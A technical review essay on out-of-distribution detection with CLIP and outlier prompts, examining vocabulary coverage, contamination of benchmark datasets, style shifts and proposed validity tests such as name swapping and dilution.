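Two of the columns don't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. The EOE column uses EOE's own score, with the subtracted term, and the column without outlier prompts shows the best of seven scores for each model, chosen using these same images.

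The WordNet list lowered the mean by only 3.2 points and made two models worse, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues had chosen its length to suit this test. NegLabel's selection is likely to drop "tayra" because it is close to "weasel". The siblings lowered the mean by 19.2 points, which is 30% of the difference between using no outlier prompts and using the true names.

EOE's 70.2% depends heavily on its prompt. Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-3.5 and tried all three prompts. The fine-grained prompt gave 70.2%, the far-outlier prompt 78.4% and the near-outlier prompt 83.4%, compared with 79.7% for MCM. The names also varied between runs. Over 30 runs of the fine-grained prompt, the mean FPR95 had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so a single run could produce a much better or worse detector by luck.

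Siblings are not a better vocabulary in general. On a set of plant photographs, the system accepted 40.4% of outliers with siblings and 1.2% with the WordNet words. Averaged over 13 other outlier datasets, it accepted 58.3% with siblings, 47.2% with WordNet and 46.8% with both lists together. No vocabulary was best on every dataset, so a user choosing one still has to guess what kind of outlier will arrive.

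### Is the vocabulary the bottleneck?

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that "the representation suffices, and the negative vocabulary is the bottleneck". By representation they mean the embeddings. Their main evidence is that replacing the siblings with the true names cut the mean FPR95 from 58.6% to 13.8%, with the model, the images and the formula unchanged. The embeddings must therefore already have held much of the information needed to separate these outliers from known images.

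Whether the representation is good enough depends on the model. With the true names, SigLIP2-g accepted 6.0% of the outliers, or about 39 of the 655 images. CLIP-B/16, the mid-sized model used in most research on outlier prompts, accepted 33.6%, or about 220. Both models had the same names, so the difference must come from the models. SigLIP2-g is about 13 times as large as CLIP-B/16 and classifies the known images more accurately (88.6% against 73.5%).

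Cao and colleagues found larger recognition failures when they split specialised datasets in half and used one half as the known classes. They ran CLIP-B/16 with EOE's names and then with the true names of the outlier half. The figures are FPR95.

| Dataset | No outlier prompts (MCM) | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.6% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Cars | 84.0% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Pets | 63.9% | 52.6% | 29.2% |
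| Food | 43.4% | 38.0% | 11.3% |

For food, most of the remaining error disappears with the right names, so the vocabulary was the main obstacle. For birds and cars, more than half of the outliers pass as known classes even with the right names. CLIP apparently can't tell one sparrow or car model from another well enough for the names to help. Some of the error may also come from the score. With the proposed names for birds, raising β from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered FPR95 from 74.7% to 69.4%, so a better setting might also lower the error with the true names.

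The image selection for Fi-ImageNet-1k also favours the oracle vocabulary. Annotators kept an image only if they could agree on a specific name for it, and they left out 980 ambiguous images. Nameable images are likely to be easier for a vision-language model too. A detector in use would also have to handle the blurred, partial and puzzling images that the annotators left out, and for many of those no true name is available to use as a prompt.

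GPT-5.4 both wrote the sibling list and described the images for the annotators, so some of the "true" names may follow its wording. That would make the gap between the siblings and the true names look smaller than it is.

### What the short list leaves out

The two vocabularies in the central comparison differ in size as well as correctness. The oracle vocabulary has 522 names, while the sibling list has about 19,600. Switching to the true names therefore also removes thousands of wrong names that resemble the known classes.

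Such distractors matter because they draw known images away from their own names. Suppose a photograph of a weasel, a known class, has cosine 0.30 with "weasel" and 0.28 with each similar animal among the outlier prompts (invented figures). If the list contains one such animal, the known share at *T* = 0.01 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.88$$

and if it contains 20, the known share is

$$\frac{1}{1+20e^{-2}} = 0.27$$

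If many known images lose known share in this way, the threshold must drop to keep accepting 95% of known images, and more outliers pass. The sibling list has up to 20 close rivals for every known class. The oracle vocabulary has only 522 names for 1,000 known classes, so many known classes probably have no close rival in it.

Some results in the supplement suggest that longer lists do harm, but only by a few points. Adding 20,000 WordNet words to the siblings raised the mean FPR95 from 58.6% to 62.8%. Pooling the siblings from ten runs, which gave about 74 per class instead of 20, raised it to 60.9%. Asking for fewer than 20 siblings per class also made every model worse, so a short list has no advantage in itself.

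These results make it unlikely that distractors explain most of the 45-point gap, but they can't rule it out. The longer lists may have added some true names as well as distractors, which would hide part of the harm. The shorter sibling lists lost useful names as well as distractors. None of these comparisons tests a complete set of true names mixed with thousands of similar distractors.

A fair test would add the 522 true names to the 19,600 siblings and change nothing else. If FPR95 were near 14%, missing names would be the main problem, and a system that proposed enough names could solve it. If it were near 59%, the system would also have to select which names to leave out. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes this test.

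### Measuring coverage separately

Detection accuracy depends on both coverage and recognition. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures coverage alone. For each true outlier class, it finds the closest word in its vocabulary by cosine similarity between text embeddings, then averages these similarities across classes. The measure uses the true outlier classes only to grade the vocabulary afterwards, so it doesn't reveal them to the detector.

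NegAS works with object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The main experiments used YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text, with 20 known classes. GPT-4o generated more than 200 outlier names. NegAS kept the names of objects that CLIP scored as visually similar to known objects, then chose the 20 of these with meanings farthest from the known names. It also trained part of the text prompt on images of the known classes, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for untrained CLIP.

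The average similarity to the nearest chosen word was 0.65 for the outlier classes from MS-COCO and 0.40 for those from OpenImages, another large photograph collection. FPR95 was 9.9% on MS-COCO and 23.3% on OpenImages, so the better-covered outliers were also easier to detect. This is weak evidence that coverage caused the difference, because there are only two datasets and they differ in many other ways. To judge whether 0.40 is low, we would also need a baseline, such as the score of 20 random nouns.

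Zhang, Li and Wang tried to improve coverage by adding random noise to the outlier prompts' embeddings during training, so that each word would stand for a wider region. At the noise level they chose, FPR95 on OpenImages fell from 33.4% to 23.3%, while MS-COCO stayed at 9.9%. This fits the idea that noise fills gaps in coverage, but a smaller amount of noise made the OpenImages results slightly worse than no noise, and a larger amount made them much worse.

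The comparison between the language model and a dictionary has the same weakness. With 20 words each, the language model's list gave 23.3% on OpenImages and the dictionary's gave 42.4%. With 10 words the figures were 40.6% and 45.0%, and with 30 they were 38.2% and 40.8%. The language model's words did better each time, but by a large margin only at 20 words, the length the researchers adopted. Counting how many true outlier classes had a close match at each length would show whether the 20-word list covered more of them.

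## Are the outlier classes in the benchmarks really unseen?

A high detection score is evidence about unknown classes only if the outlier images show classes outside the known list and the detector separates them by class. Neither condition holds reliably in the standard ImageNet tests, because many outlier images contain known classes and many come from sources whose images look different. CLIP's training data also probably included nearly all of the outlier classes, together with their names.

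### Classes that CLIP has already met

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders cannot count how often a class occurs in them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) counted concepts in public datasets of the same kind and found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore raises accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and models do badly on rare concepts.

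If outlier detection follows the same pattern, adding the name of a common class should help more than adding the name of a rare one. *In or Out?* includes a rough test of the effect of exposure, using image classifiers that are never given class names as text. Some of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, before they learned the 1,000 known classes. ImageNet-21k contains only some of the test's outlier classes, so if exposure helps, the extra training should make the most difference for those classes.

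The result depends on which score is used. The table averages the published figures for seven network designs, each with and without the extra training. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those typical of the known classes, adjusted for how much those features usually vary.

| Score | Fall in FPR95, outlier classes in ImageNet-21k | Fall in FPR95, other outlier classes |
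|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

With the softmax share, the extra training helped about twice as much on the classes it covered as on the others, but with the Mahalanobis distance it helped more on the others. The researchers saw no substantial difference overall and warned that the two groups differ in difficulty and size (nine classes versus 55). Exposure might matter more for outlier prompts, which work only if the model has linked a name to the right pictures.

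A detector may accept an outlier class as known even when its network has learned that class. A vision transformer (a common type of image network) that could choose among the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal as "fur seal" and 6% as "sea lion". The best detector in the study used a transformer with the same kind of pretraining, but it could choose only among the 1,000 known classes, which include "sea lion" but not "fur seal". This detector accepted 98% of the fur seals as known.

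### Outlier images that show known classes

*In or Out?* also checks 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some datasets have whole categories that overlap with ImageNet. Places, for example, has a "hayfield" category, while ImageNet has "hay", and its "underwater" photographs mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. In other cases a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. The "striped" category in Textures often shows zebras, another ImageNet class.

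After unclear images were excluded, known classes were found in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images. The rate was 57.0% for Species, a set of wildlife photographs, and 4.9% for OpenImage-O, which human labellers had screened.

Outlier images that contain a known object can make a better model look worse. In one example, a transformer confidently recognised a pole, a known class, beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker network missed the pole, gave the image a low score and was credited with detecting an outlier. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes were on images that did contain a known object.

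Removing the contaminated images from the Places sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with the softmax share and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the gap between the two methods grew. The cleaning sometimes changed the ranking of the methods too. With another network and dataset, one method dropped from second place to joint fifth out of eleven, although it was only about three points behind first place.

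Contamination can have the opposite effect on detectors with outlier prompts, making them look better than they are. A detector that flags every image without a known object, and treats images that contain one like any other known image, would accept 95% of the contaminated images at the usual threshold. Its FPR95 on Places would then be 56.5%. The table compares this figure with the results Jiang and colleagues report for the mid-sized CLIP model.

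| Outlier dataset | Images with a known class | FPR95 of the imagined detector | MCM | NegLabel | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 32.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 24.9% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 46.2% | 35.6% | 25.3% |

All three CLIP methods beat the imagined detector on Places, which they can do only by flagging images that contain known classes as outliers. If the audit's sample is representative, NegLabel flagged at least 40% of those images, and the version with the true names flagged at least 57%, probably because "hayfield" describes a picture of a hayfield better than "hay" does. Part of the gain from the true names on Places therefore reflects agreement with the dataset's labels, even for images that may well belong to a known class.

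Whether these are real mistakes depends on the task. *In or Out?* counts an image as an outlier only if no known object is visible, even in the background. Someone who wants to sort photographs by their main subject might be happy for the detector to flag a hayfield. If a benchmark doesn't specify which of these images count as outliers, we can't know whether a lower error rate is an improvement.

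To avoid the problem, the researchers built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images from 64 outlier classes, and checked every image themselves. Detecting outliers in NINCO is hard. The best detector accepted 84% of the donuts, often classifying them as bagels, and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese, which it confused with carbonara. CLIP, given only the names of the known classes, was not competitive with the ImageNet classifiers. On the outlier classes outside ImageNet-21k, a large CLIP model had an average FPR95 of about 56%, compared with 32% for the best detector.

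### New classes or new image styles?

An outlier set with no known objects can still differ from ImageNet in how its images look. Researchers call a change in the classes a semantic shift and a change in how the images look a covariate shift. If both happen together, a high score may come from the difference in look alone.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to change the classes while keeping the style nearly constant. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes. They removed broader and narrower terms for known classes, since a photograph of a "frozen dessert" may show ice cream. They also removed pairs that people can hardly tell apart, such as "viola" and "violin", and every living thing, because the categories for organisms overlap in confusing ways. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

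They then tested nine detection methods on 13 networks trained on ImageNet. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, the best method beat the largest softmax share by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, that method did 0.3 points worse than the softmax share, and none of the nine beat it by as much as one point. One method gained 0.7 points there because it gave higher scores to known images that the network had misclassified. It ranked the outliers almost exactly as before, so the gain did not come from better detection of new classes.

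The detectors also reacted strongly to style when the class stayed the same. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known classes with ordinary photographs of new ones, all nine methods scored below 50%, so they usually rated the sketch as more of an outlier than the photograph. Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich. A detector called ViM had rated the original photograph as more likely to belong to a known class than 99% of the outliers, but the figure fell to 62% after the zoom.

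The clearest evidence comes from networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. Detectors built on these networks still flagged blurred photographs as outliers and accepted noisy ones as known. On ImageNet-OOD they scored about 50%, the chance level expected of untrained networks. A detector can therefore separate two datasets well above chance without having learned anything about what the pictures show.

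These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't measure how much style contributes to CLIP's results. Rozumnyi and colleagues also doubt that ImageNet-OOD fully removes the problem, because its outliers did not go through the selection process that produced the 1,000-class dataset.

### Splitting ImageNet itself

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CLIP-based methods on a split of ImageNet's own classes. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 558 groups by their parent category in WordNet, then divided each group between the known and the outlier side. Dalmatians, for example, became a known class and Great Pyrenees dogs an outlier class. The result, ImageNet-X, has 500 classes and 25,000 images on each side. Both halves come from the same dataset, so a method can hardly separate them by overall differences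 in style. Both probably appeared equally often in CLIP's training data, so familiarity alone shouldn't separate them either.

The split is less strict than the dog example suggests. The 1,000 classes fall into 558 groups, so many groups must contain only one class, which has no close relative on the other side of the split.

ImageNet-FS-X adds three more versions of ImageNet: a newly collected test set, artistic renderings and digitally degraded images. Each version includes images from both known and outlier classes, so a change of style does not indicate an outlier.

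Wilds-FS-X uses two practical datasets. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 91 animals as known classes and another 90 animals plus empty frames as outliers. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, half of which are known classes. The test sets include images from new camera locations and later years.

Noda and colleagues tested nine methods, and the table gives AUROC for six. CoOp and NegPrompt learn their prompts from 16 images per known class, and only NegPrompt also learns outlier prompts. The "far" column combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The "near" column combines NINCO with SSB-hard, where the earlier audit found known classes in 42% of the images.

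| Method | Far | Near | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

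NegLabel was the best of the nine methods on the far outliers but fell below MCM on ImageNet-X, where its 10,000 dictionary words made detection about two points worse. NegLabel's mining step probably discarded the names of the known classes' close relatives, as it does with other near outliers. NegLabel's drop of 22.7 points between the two tests has at least two possible causes, since the ImageNet-X outliers are closer in meaning to the known classes and don't differ from them in style. MCM, which uses no outlier words, dropped by 16.2 points.

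Every method scored 3.7 to 7.3 points lower on ImageNet-FS-X, but their order hardly changed. NegLabel lost the least, which fits the idea that outlier prompts cancel a general drop in an image's cosine similarities. Jiang and colleagues had also found NegLabel less sensitive to style than MCM, which they attribute to NegLabel's sum over all the known names.

On iWildCam, CLIP without extra training named only 8% of the known animals correctly at familiar camera locations and 15% at new ones. Yet MCM and NegLabel reached AUROCs of 76% and 79%. Such good detection with so little recognition is suspicious, and the empty frames are one possible explanation. A detector that ranked every empty frame below every animal and guessed on the rest would reach an AUROC of 78.7% if just 57% of the outlier images were empty. Noda and colleagues don't report the result without these frames, so the score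 may reflect how well the detector separates animals from empty frames.

Better recognition of the known animals did not improve detection. CoOp raised accuracy to about 41%, but its AUROC was five points lower than MCM's. On FMoW, all nine methods scored between 51% and 57%. CLIP correctly classified only about a fifth of the known facilities there, and adding outlier prompts brought detection barely above chance.

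### Why is iNaturalist so easy?

The iNaturalist set in the standard ImageNet benchmark contains photographs of 110 plant species. NegLabel reaches 99.49% AUROC on it, compared with 90.22% on Textures. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is because ImageNet has many animals and foods, so plants are further from its classes than the other outliers are. Scene photographs often contain several things besides the labelled one and are easier to confuse with known images.

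WordNet may matter just as much. It lists plants down to fern genera such as Amauropelta, and mining can keep these words because ImageNet has few plant classes. The table gives AUROC for several versions of the test with the same CLIP model.

| Version | iNaturalist | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier prompts (MCM) | 94.59% | 90.31% | 86.12% |
| 100 random WordNet words | 96.06% | 88.06% | 84.84% |
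| NegLabel | 99.49% | 91.64% | 90.22% |
| NegLabel with Wikipedia titles | 96.07% | 90.09% | 73.38% |
| NegLabel with *T* = 10 | 98.10% | 69.55% | 77.12% |
| Matches with outlier words only | 98.97% | 62.04% | 75.47% |
| True outlier names | 99.57% | 94.28% | 95.30% |

Some results support the explanation based on distance. Plants are easy to detect as outliers even without outlier words. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that one ImageNet classifier accepted only 1.2% of them. In CLIP, a bad choice of temperature ruins the results on Places but hardly affects those on iNaturalist.

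But distance alone does not explain why the source of the words matters so much. FPR95 on iNaturalist was 32% with MCM, 21% with English Wikipedia titles, 47% with French ones and 2% with WordNet. Even 100 random WordNet words lowered it to 20%, though they made detection worse on the other three datasets. Plant names would explain this. If one word in 20 named a plant (an invented figure), 99.4% of random 100-word lists would contain at least one plant name. A single general word such as "shrub" could help with many of the 110 species.

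Both explanations can be true, since mining may keep the plant words because plants are far from the known classes. Rerunning NegLabel without plant words would show how much they contribute. Either way, 99.49% mostly reflects the difference between plants and everything else. The true names add only 0.08 points, so the test shows almost nothing about whether CLIP can tell one species from another.

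Contamination also affects the comparison with Textures. If a detector ranked outlier images that contain known classes the same way as ordinary known images and detected all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be one minus half the contaminated share. This would be 98.8% on iNaturalist and 87.2% on Textures, a larger gap than NegLabel's. NegLabel exceeds both figures, so it must flag some images that contain known classes as outliers, and its nine-point gap cannot reflect only what CLIP knows about plants and textures.

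### Is earlier exposure a fair objection?

Jiang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their dictionary may contain the names of the test's outlier classes. They think this is fair if the dictionary is large enough, and compare it to testing a vision-language model on zero-shot tasks even though it may have seen relevant data in training. The same reply works for CLIP's pretraining, since knowledge of a class has to be learned from something. A person who recognises a zebra has also seen zebras before or heard them described, and we still say that person knows what a zebra is.

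This is a good answer if the question is whether CLIP recognises common classes. CLIP matches names to photographs it has probably not seen, which takes more than remembering individual pictures. If a user expects the outliers to be ordinary objects and animals, a test with them is appropriate, and CLIP's earlier exposure to them will help in practice too.

The reply does not justify extending the result to classes that are rare in the training data, such as an uncommon beetle. A detector might still flag the beetle because "insect" fits it better than any known class, but this method would fail if the known classes included a similar beetle.

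A model can't have learned about a class during training if the class didn't exist until afterward. Suppose a company launches a new household device. If its name combines familiar words, CLIP's text encoder may place it near related concepts. If the name is a made-up word, CLIP has had no chance to link it to pictures, and adding it to the list of outlier classes may do no more than adding "braxl". The detector would then have to rely on the names of similar things or on a real ability to reject images that don't fit the known classes.

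The standard ImageNet benchmark can't test how well CLIP handles classes it never saw in training. Its scene, texture and plant datasets date from 2010 to 2018, before CLIP's release in 2021. ImageNet-X reuses classes that were already in ImageNet, and NINCO's newer photographs show familiar things like seals and donuts. A method could score well on all these tests and still fail completely on anything that first appeared after CLIP's training data ended.

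## Which tests would separate knowledge from its imitations?

A detector can reach a high AUROC by recognising the outlier classes, by benefiting from the scoring rule, or by responding to a difference in how two datasets look. To find out which applies to a particular model, researchers need experiments in which the three lead to different results. Seven such experiments are possible with CLIP or a similar model, and researchers have already run parts of most of them.

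### Ideas from other fields

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account of the idea, which concerns attributes that nobody can measure directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the account's core criteria are that different measures of the same ability should agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity).

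Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. An outlier benchmark could have the same fault if it ranks detectors by their sensitivity to image style.

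Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In one experiment they retell, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and their ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell. In a toy example, a neural network learned to tell stars from moons by their position, because the training pictures always showed them in different corners. The mistake showed only when the shapes were moved, because ordinary test pictures had the same layout as the training pictures.

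Another useful method comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers that read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A probe may succeed because the activity contains the property or because the probe has learned the task itself. To distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained the same probes on random labels, giving each distinct word one random part of speech that it kept wherever it appeared. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. On the real labels, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a larger neural network 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points.

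### What each test should show

The researcher keeps the model, the list of known classes, the formula and the temperature fixed, because changing the formula alone can move the results by many points. Unless a test requires otherwise, the researcher also supplies the true outlier names, so that the model doesn't fail on an outlier it recognizes just because the name is missing from the prompts. Fi-ImageNet-1k would suit most of the tests, since it has 655 outlier images with verified names.

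| Test | If the model recognises the outliers | If the words only rescale the score | If the datasets differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Most outliers match their own name, and these are easier to detect | Misnamed outliers are as easy to detect | Misnamed outliers are as easy to detect |
| Meaning swap | Wrong words remove most of the gain | Wrong words work as well | Wrong words work as well if they suit the same kind of photograph |
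| Dilution | Distant words do little harm, similar ones do more | No change | Little change |
| Removing a known class | Adding its name as an outlier prompt helps a lot | Its name helps no more than other words | Detection falls to chance |
| Rewording | Synonyms change little, wrong names change a lot | Neither changes much | Neither changes much |
| Rare, common and new classes | The gain shrinks for rare and new classes | The gain is the same for all | The gain depends on where the photographs come from |
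| Fixed threshold | It works on any set whose classes the list covers | It works only where outliers fit the known names poorly | It fails when the source of the photographs changes |

In two other explanations, the model does recognise the outliers. If the gain depends on the list of outlier classes being short and correct, diluting the list should reduce the gain. The gain should also be smaller for rare and new classes if it depends on the model's familiarity with the classes.

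### Naming the outliers

For each outlier image, the researcher ranks the outlier names by cosine similarity to the image and records whether the image's own name comes first. With the 522 names in Fi-ImageNet-1k, guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. The ranking should exclude the known names, because if an image's own name also had to score higher than every known name, the correctly named images would have a low known share almost by definition.

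The next step is to calculate AUROC separately for the outliers that the model named correctly and for the rest. Each outlier contributes equally to AUROC, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *q* is the share of outliers named correctly. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is high and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is near the result without outlier prompts, the gain comes with correct naming. If the two are equal, the model can detect outliers without telling them apart.

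A wrong name can still reflect some knowledge, as when "submarine" helped flag a steam locomotive. A useful test would therefore record whether the best match at least belongs to the right broad group, such as animals or vehicles.

Studies of outlier prompts mostly report AUROC and FPR95, which don't measure naming.

### Swapping the meanings

The meaning swap applies the idea of a control task to outlier prompts. The researcher replaces the true outlier names with the same number of wrong words at the same distance from the known names, then measures how much AUROC falls. I call this fall the meaning gap.

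A researcher can get well-matched words by splitting the outlier classes at random into two halves and testing the images in each half with their own class names and with the other half's names. Each name is used once as a right word and once as a wrong one, so the two conditions match on average in how specific the words are and how far they are from the known classes. Specificity matters because, according to *NegRefine* (2025), CLIP tends to give specific labels higher similarity to an image than general terms. A control list of general words might do worse for that reason alone.

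Equal distances between texts don't guarantee equal distances between texts and images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* found this problem in dictionary-based selection, so the researcher should also check that both lists have similar cosines with the known images.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks that also applies here. Its probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Similarly, a swapped name may still carry some correct information about the image. "Stoat" is wrong for a tayra, but much less wrong than "diesel locomotive", so a small meaning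 gap could mean that the model uses only the broad meaning of the words.

Two versions of the swap can separate these cases. The first exchanges names between broad groups, so that animals get the names of vehicles, and the second gives animals the names of other animals. A model that knows only broad categories should have a large gap in the first version and a small one in the second.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning can recover a correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

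The published comparisons of true names with random or mined words only approximate the meaning swap, because they change both the words' meaning and their distance from the known classes.

### Two models with the same AUROC

Suppose a researcher runs both tests on two models with 655 outlier images. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, known names only | 72% | 72% |
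| AUROC, true outlier names | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC, swapped names | 73% | 88% |
| Meaning gap | 17 points | 2 points |
| Outliers matched to their own name | 80% | 15% |
| AUROC, correctly named outliers | 94% | 90% |
| AUROC, misnamed outliers | 74% | 90% |

Both models would show the same 18-point gain on a benchmark. Model A loses 17 of those points when the words are wrong, and it has trouble detecting outliers it can't name. Model B gains almost as much from wrong words as from right ones, and it detects misnamed outliers as easily as the others. Most of its gain must come from something other than the meanings of the names, such as a general shift in the cosines.

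Model B might still have learned something about the boundary of the known classes. A model that can reject images outside those classes wouldn't need correct outlier names, so it could also do well with swapped ones. The test that removes a known class is better suited to detecting that ability.

### How many images are enough?

FPR95 is the average of *n* yes-or-no results, one for each outlier image. If *p* is the true rate and the threshold is fixed, the standard error is

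$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4. For 655 images the limit is 1.95 percentage points, as Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate, so a 95% confidence interval extends less than 4 points to either side. They checked this by drawing 1,000 random sets of 655 images from each of 14 larger datasets. The results varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation below 2 points.

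The same limit applies to naming accuracy, and to AUROC if there are enough known images to treat them as fixed, because each outlier then contributes a number between 0 and 1. Model B named only 98 of its outliers correctly, so the AUROC for those 98 could have a standard error of up to 5 points.

Most of the seven tests compare two conditions on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose swapping the names changes the detector's decision from reject to accept for 5% of the outliers and from accept to reject for 2%, so FPR95 rises by 3 points. If each condition used separate images, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 2.8 points. With the same images, it is 1.0 point, because only the changed decisions add uncertainty.

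Large datasets with few classes can give a false sense of precision. NINCO's 5,879 images come from only 64 classes. The formula gives at most 0.65 points for that many images, but if a model tends to get all the images of a class right or all of them wrong, the number of classes matters more than the number of images. If this happened in every class, and the classes were of equal size, the limit would be 6.25 points.

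Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Diluting the list

The dilution test supplies the comparison missing from the work on Fi-ImageNet-1k, in which true names compete with thousands of wrong ones. The researcher starts with the true names and adds wrong ones in steps, up to perhaps 20,000. The researcher does this twice, once with words far from the known classes and once with close siblings of those classes.

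The kind of word should matter more than the number of words. Suppose an outlier has cosine 0.31 with its own name (invented figures again). At *T* = 0.01, that name counts as much in the known share as about 60,000 wrong words with cosine 0.20, 400 with cosine 0.25, or 20 with cosine 0.28. Thousands of unrelated words should therefore do little harm to a model that recognises the outliers, but a few words similar to the right name can compete with it.

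When performance drops, the researcher should check why. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* distinguishes known images that a detector rejects because one outlier word matches too well from those it rejects because many weak matches add up. A single strong match to a wrong name suggests that the model has confused two things. If weak matches are the cause, a different scoring formula might fix the problem without changing the model.

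In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022), adding three adversarial class names sharply reduced CLIP's classification accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. The experiment tested how well CLIP classifies images from known classes, so it doesn't show how outlier detection would change.

Rozumnyi and colleagues came closer by varying the number of siblings for each known class, but they did not add the true names. Increasing the number of siblings from 5 to 60 reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 49.9% to 40.6%, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k it levelled off near 59% between 20 and 40 siblings.

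### Removing a known class

In this test, the researcher removes a class from the list of known classes and uses images of that class as the outliers. The cleanest version is Miller and colleagues' protocol, which tests each image with and without its own class name on the list. Because the images are the same in both conditions, a detector that responded only to style would give each one the same score twice and reach an AUROC of exactly 50%.

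It matters where the removed name goes. Let *A* be the exponentiated similarity of an image to its own name, *R* the total for the other known names and *O* the total for the outlier prompts. Moving the name from the known list to the outlier prompts changes the known share from

$$\frac{A+R}{A+R+O} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{R}{A+R+O}$$

The difference is *A*/(*A* + *R* + *O*), the softmax share of the image's own name, so moving the name tests recognition again. To test rejection, the researcher has to delete the name and any synonyms among the outlier prompts.

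Miller and colleagues deleted the names and used no outlier prompts in their basic comparison. CLIP reached an AUROC of 79.7% using the largest softmax share as the score and 72.2% using the highest cosine. The best of their six models, LanguageBind, reached 85.4% with a score based on how evenly the softmax spreads over the names. These figures may be slightly too high, because the known images included only those the model had classified correctly, while the outliers included all 50,000 images, so unclear photographs were more common among the outliers.

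Blurring some of the images while their names are still on the list would also help. A model capable of rejection should accept a blurred husky when "husky" is listed and reject a sharp one when it is not. A detector that only measures how well an image fits the known names may instead reject the blurred husky and accept the sharp one.

### Changing the words but not the sense

If a score depends on the meaning of a prompt, "aeroplane" should work about as well as "airplane", but "airship" should not. A researcher can test this by making many such changes to the known and outlier names. Changes that keep the meaning should have little effect (convergent validity), and changes that alter it should have a large effect (discriminant validity).

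Two prompt wordings can have the same AUROC but flag different images. The researcher should therefore also count how many images switch between known and outlier at a fixed threshold when the wording changes.

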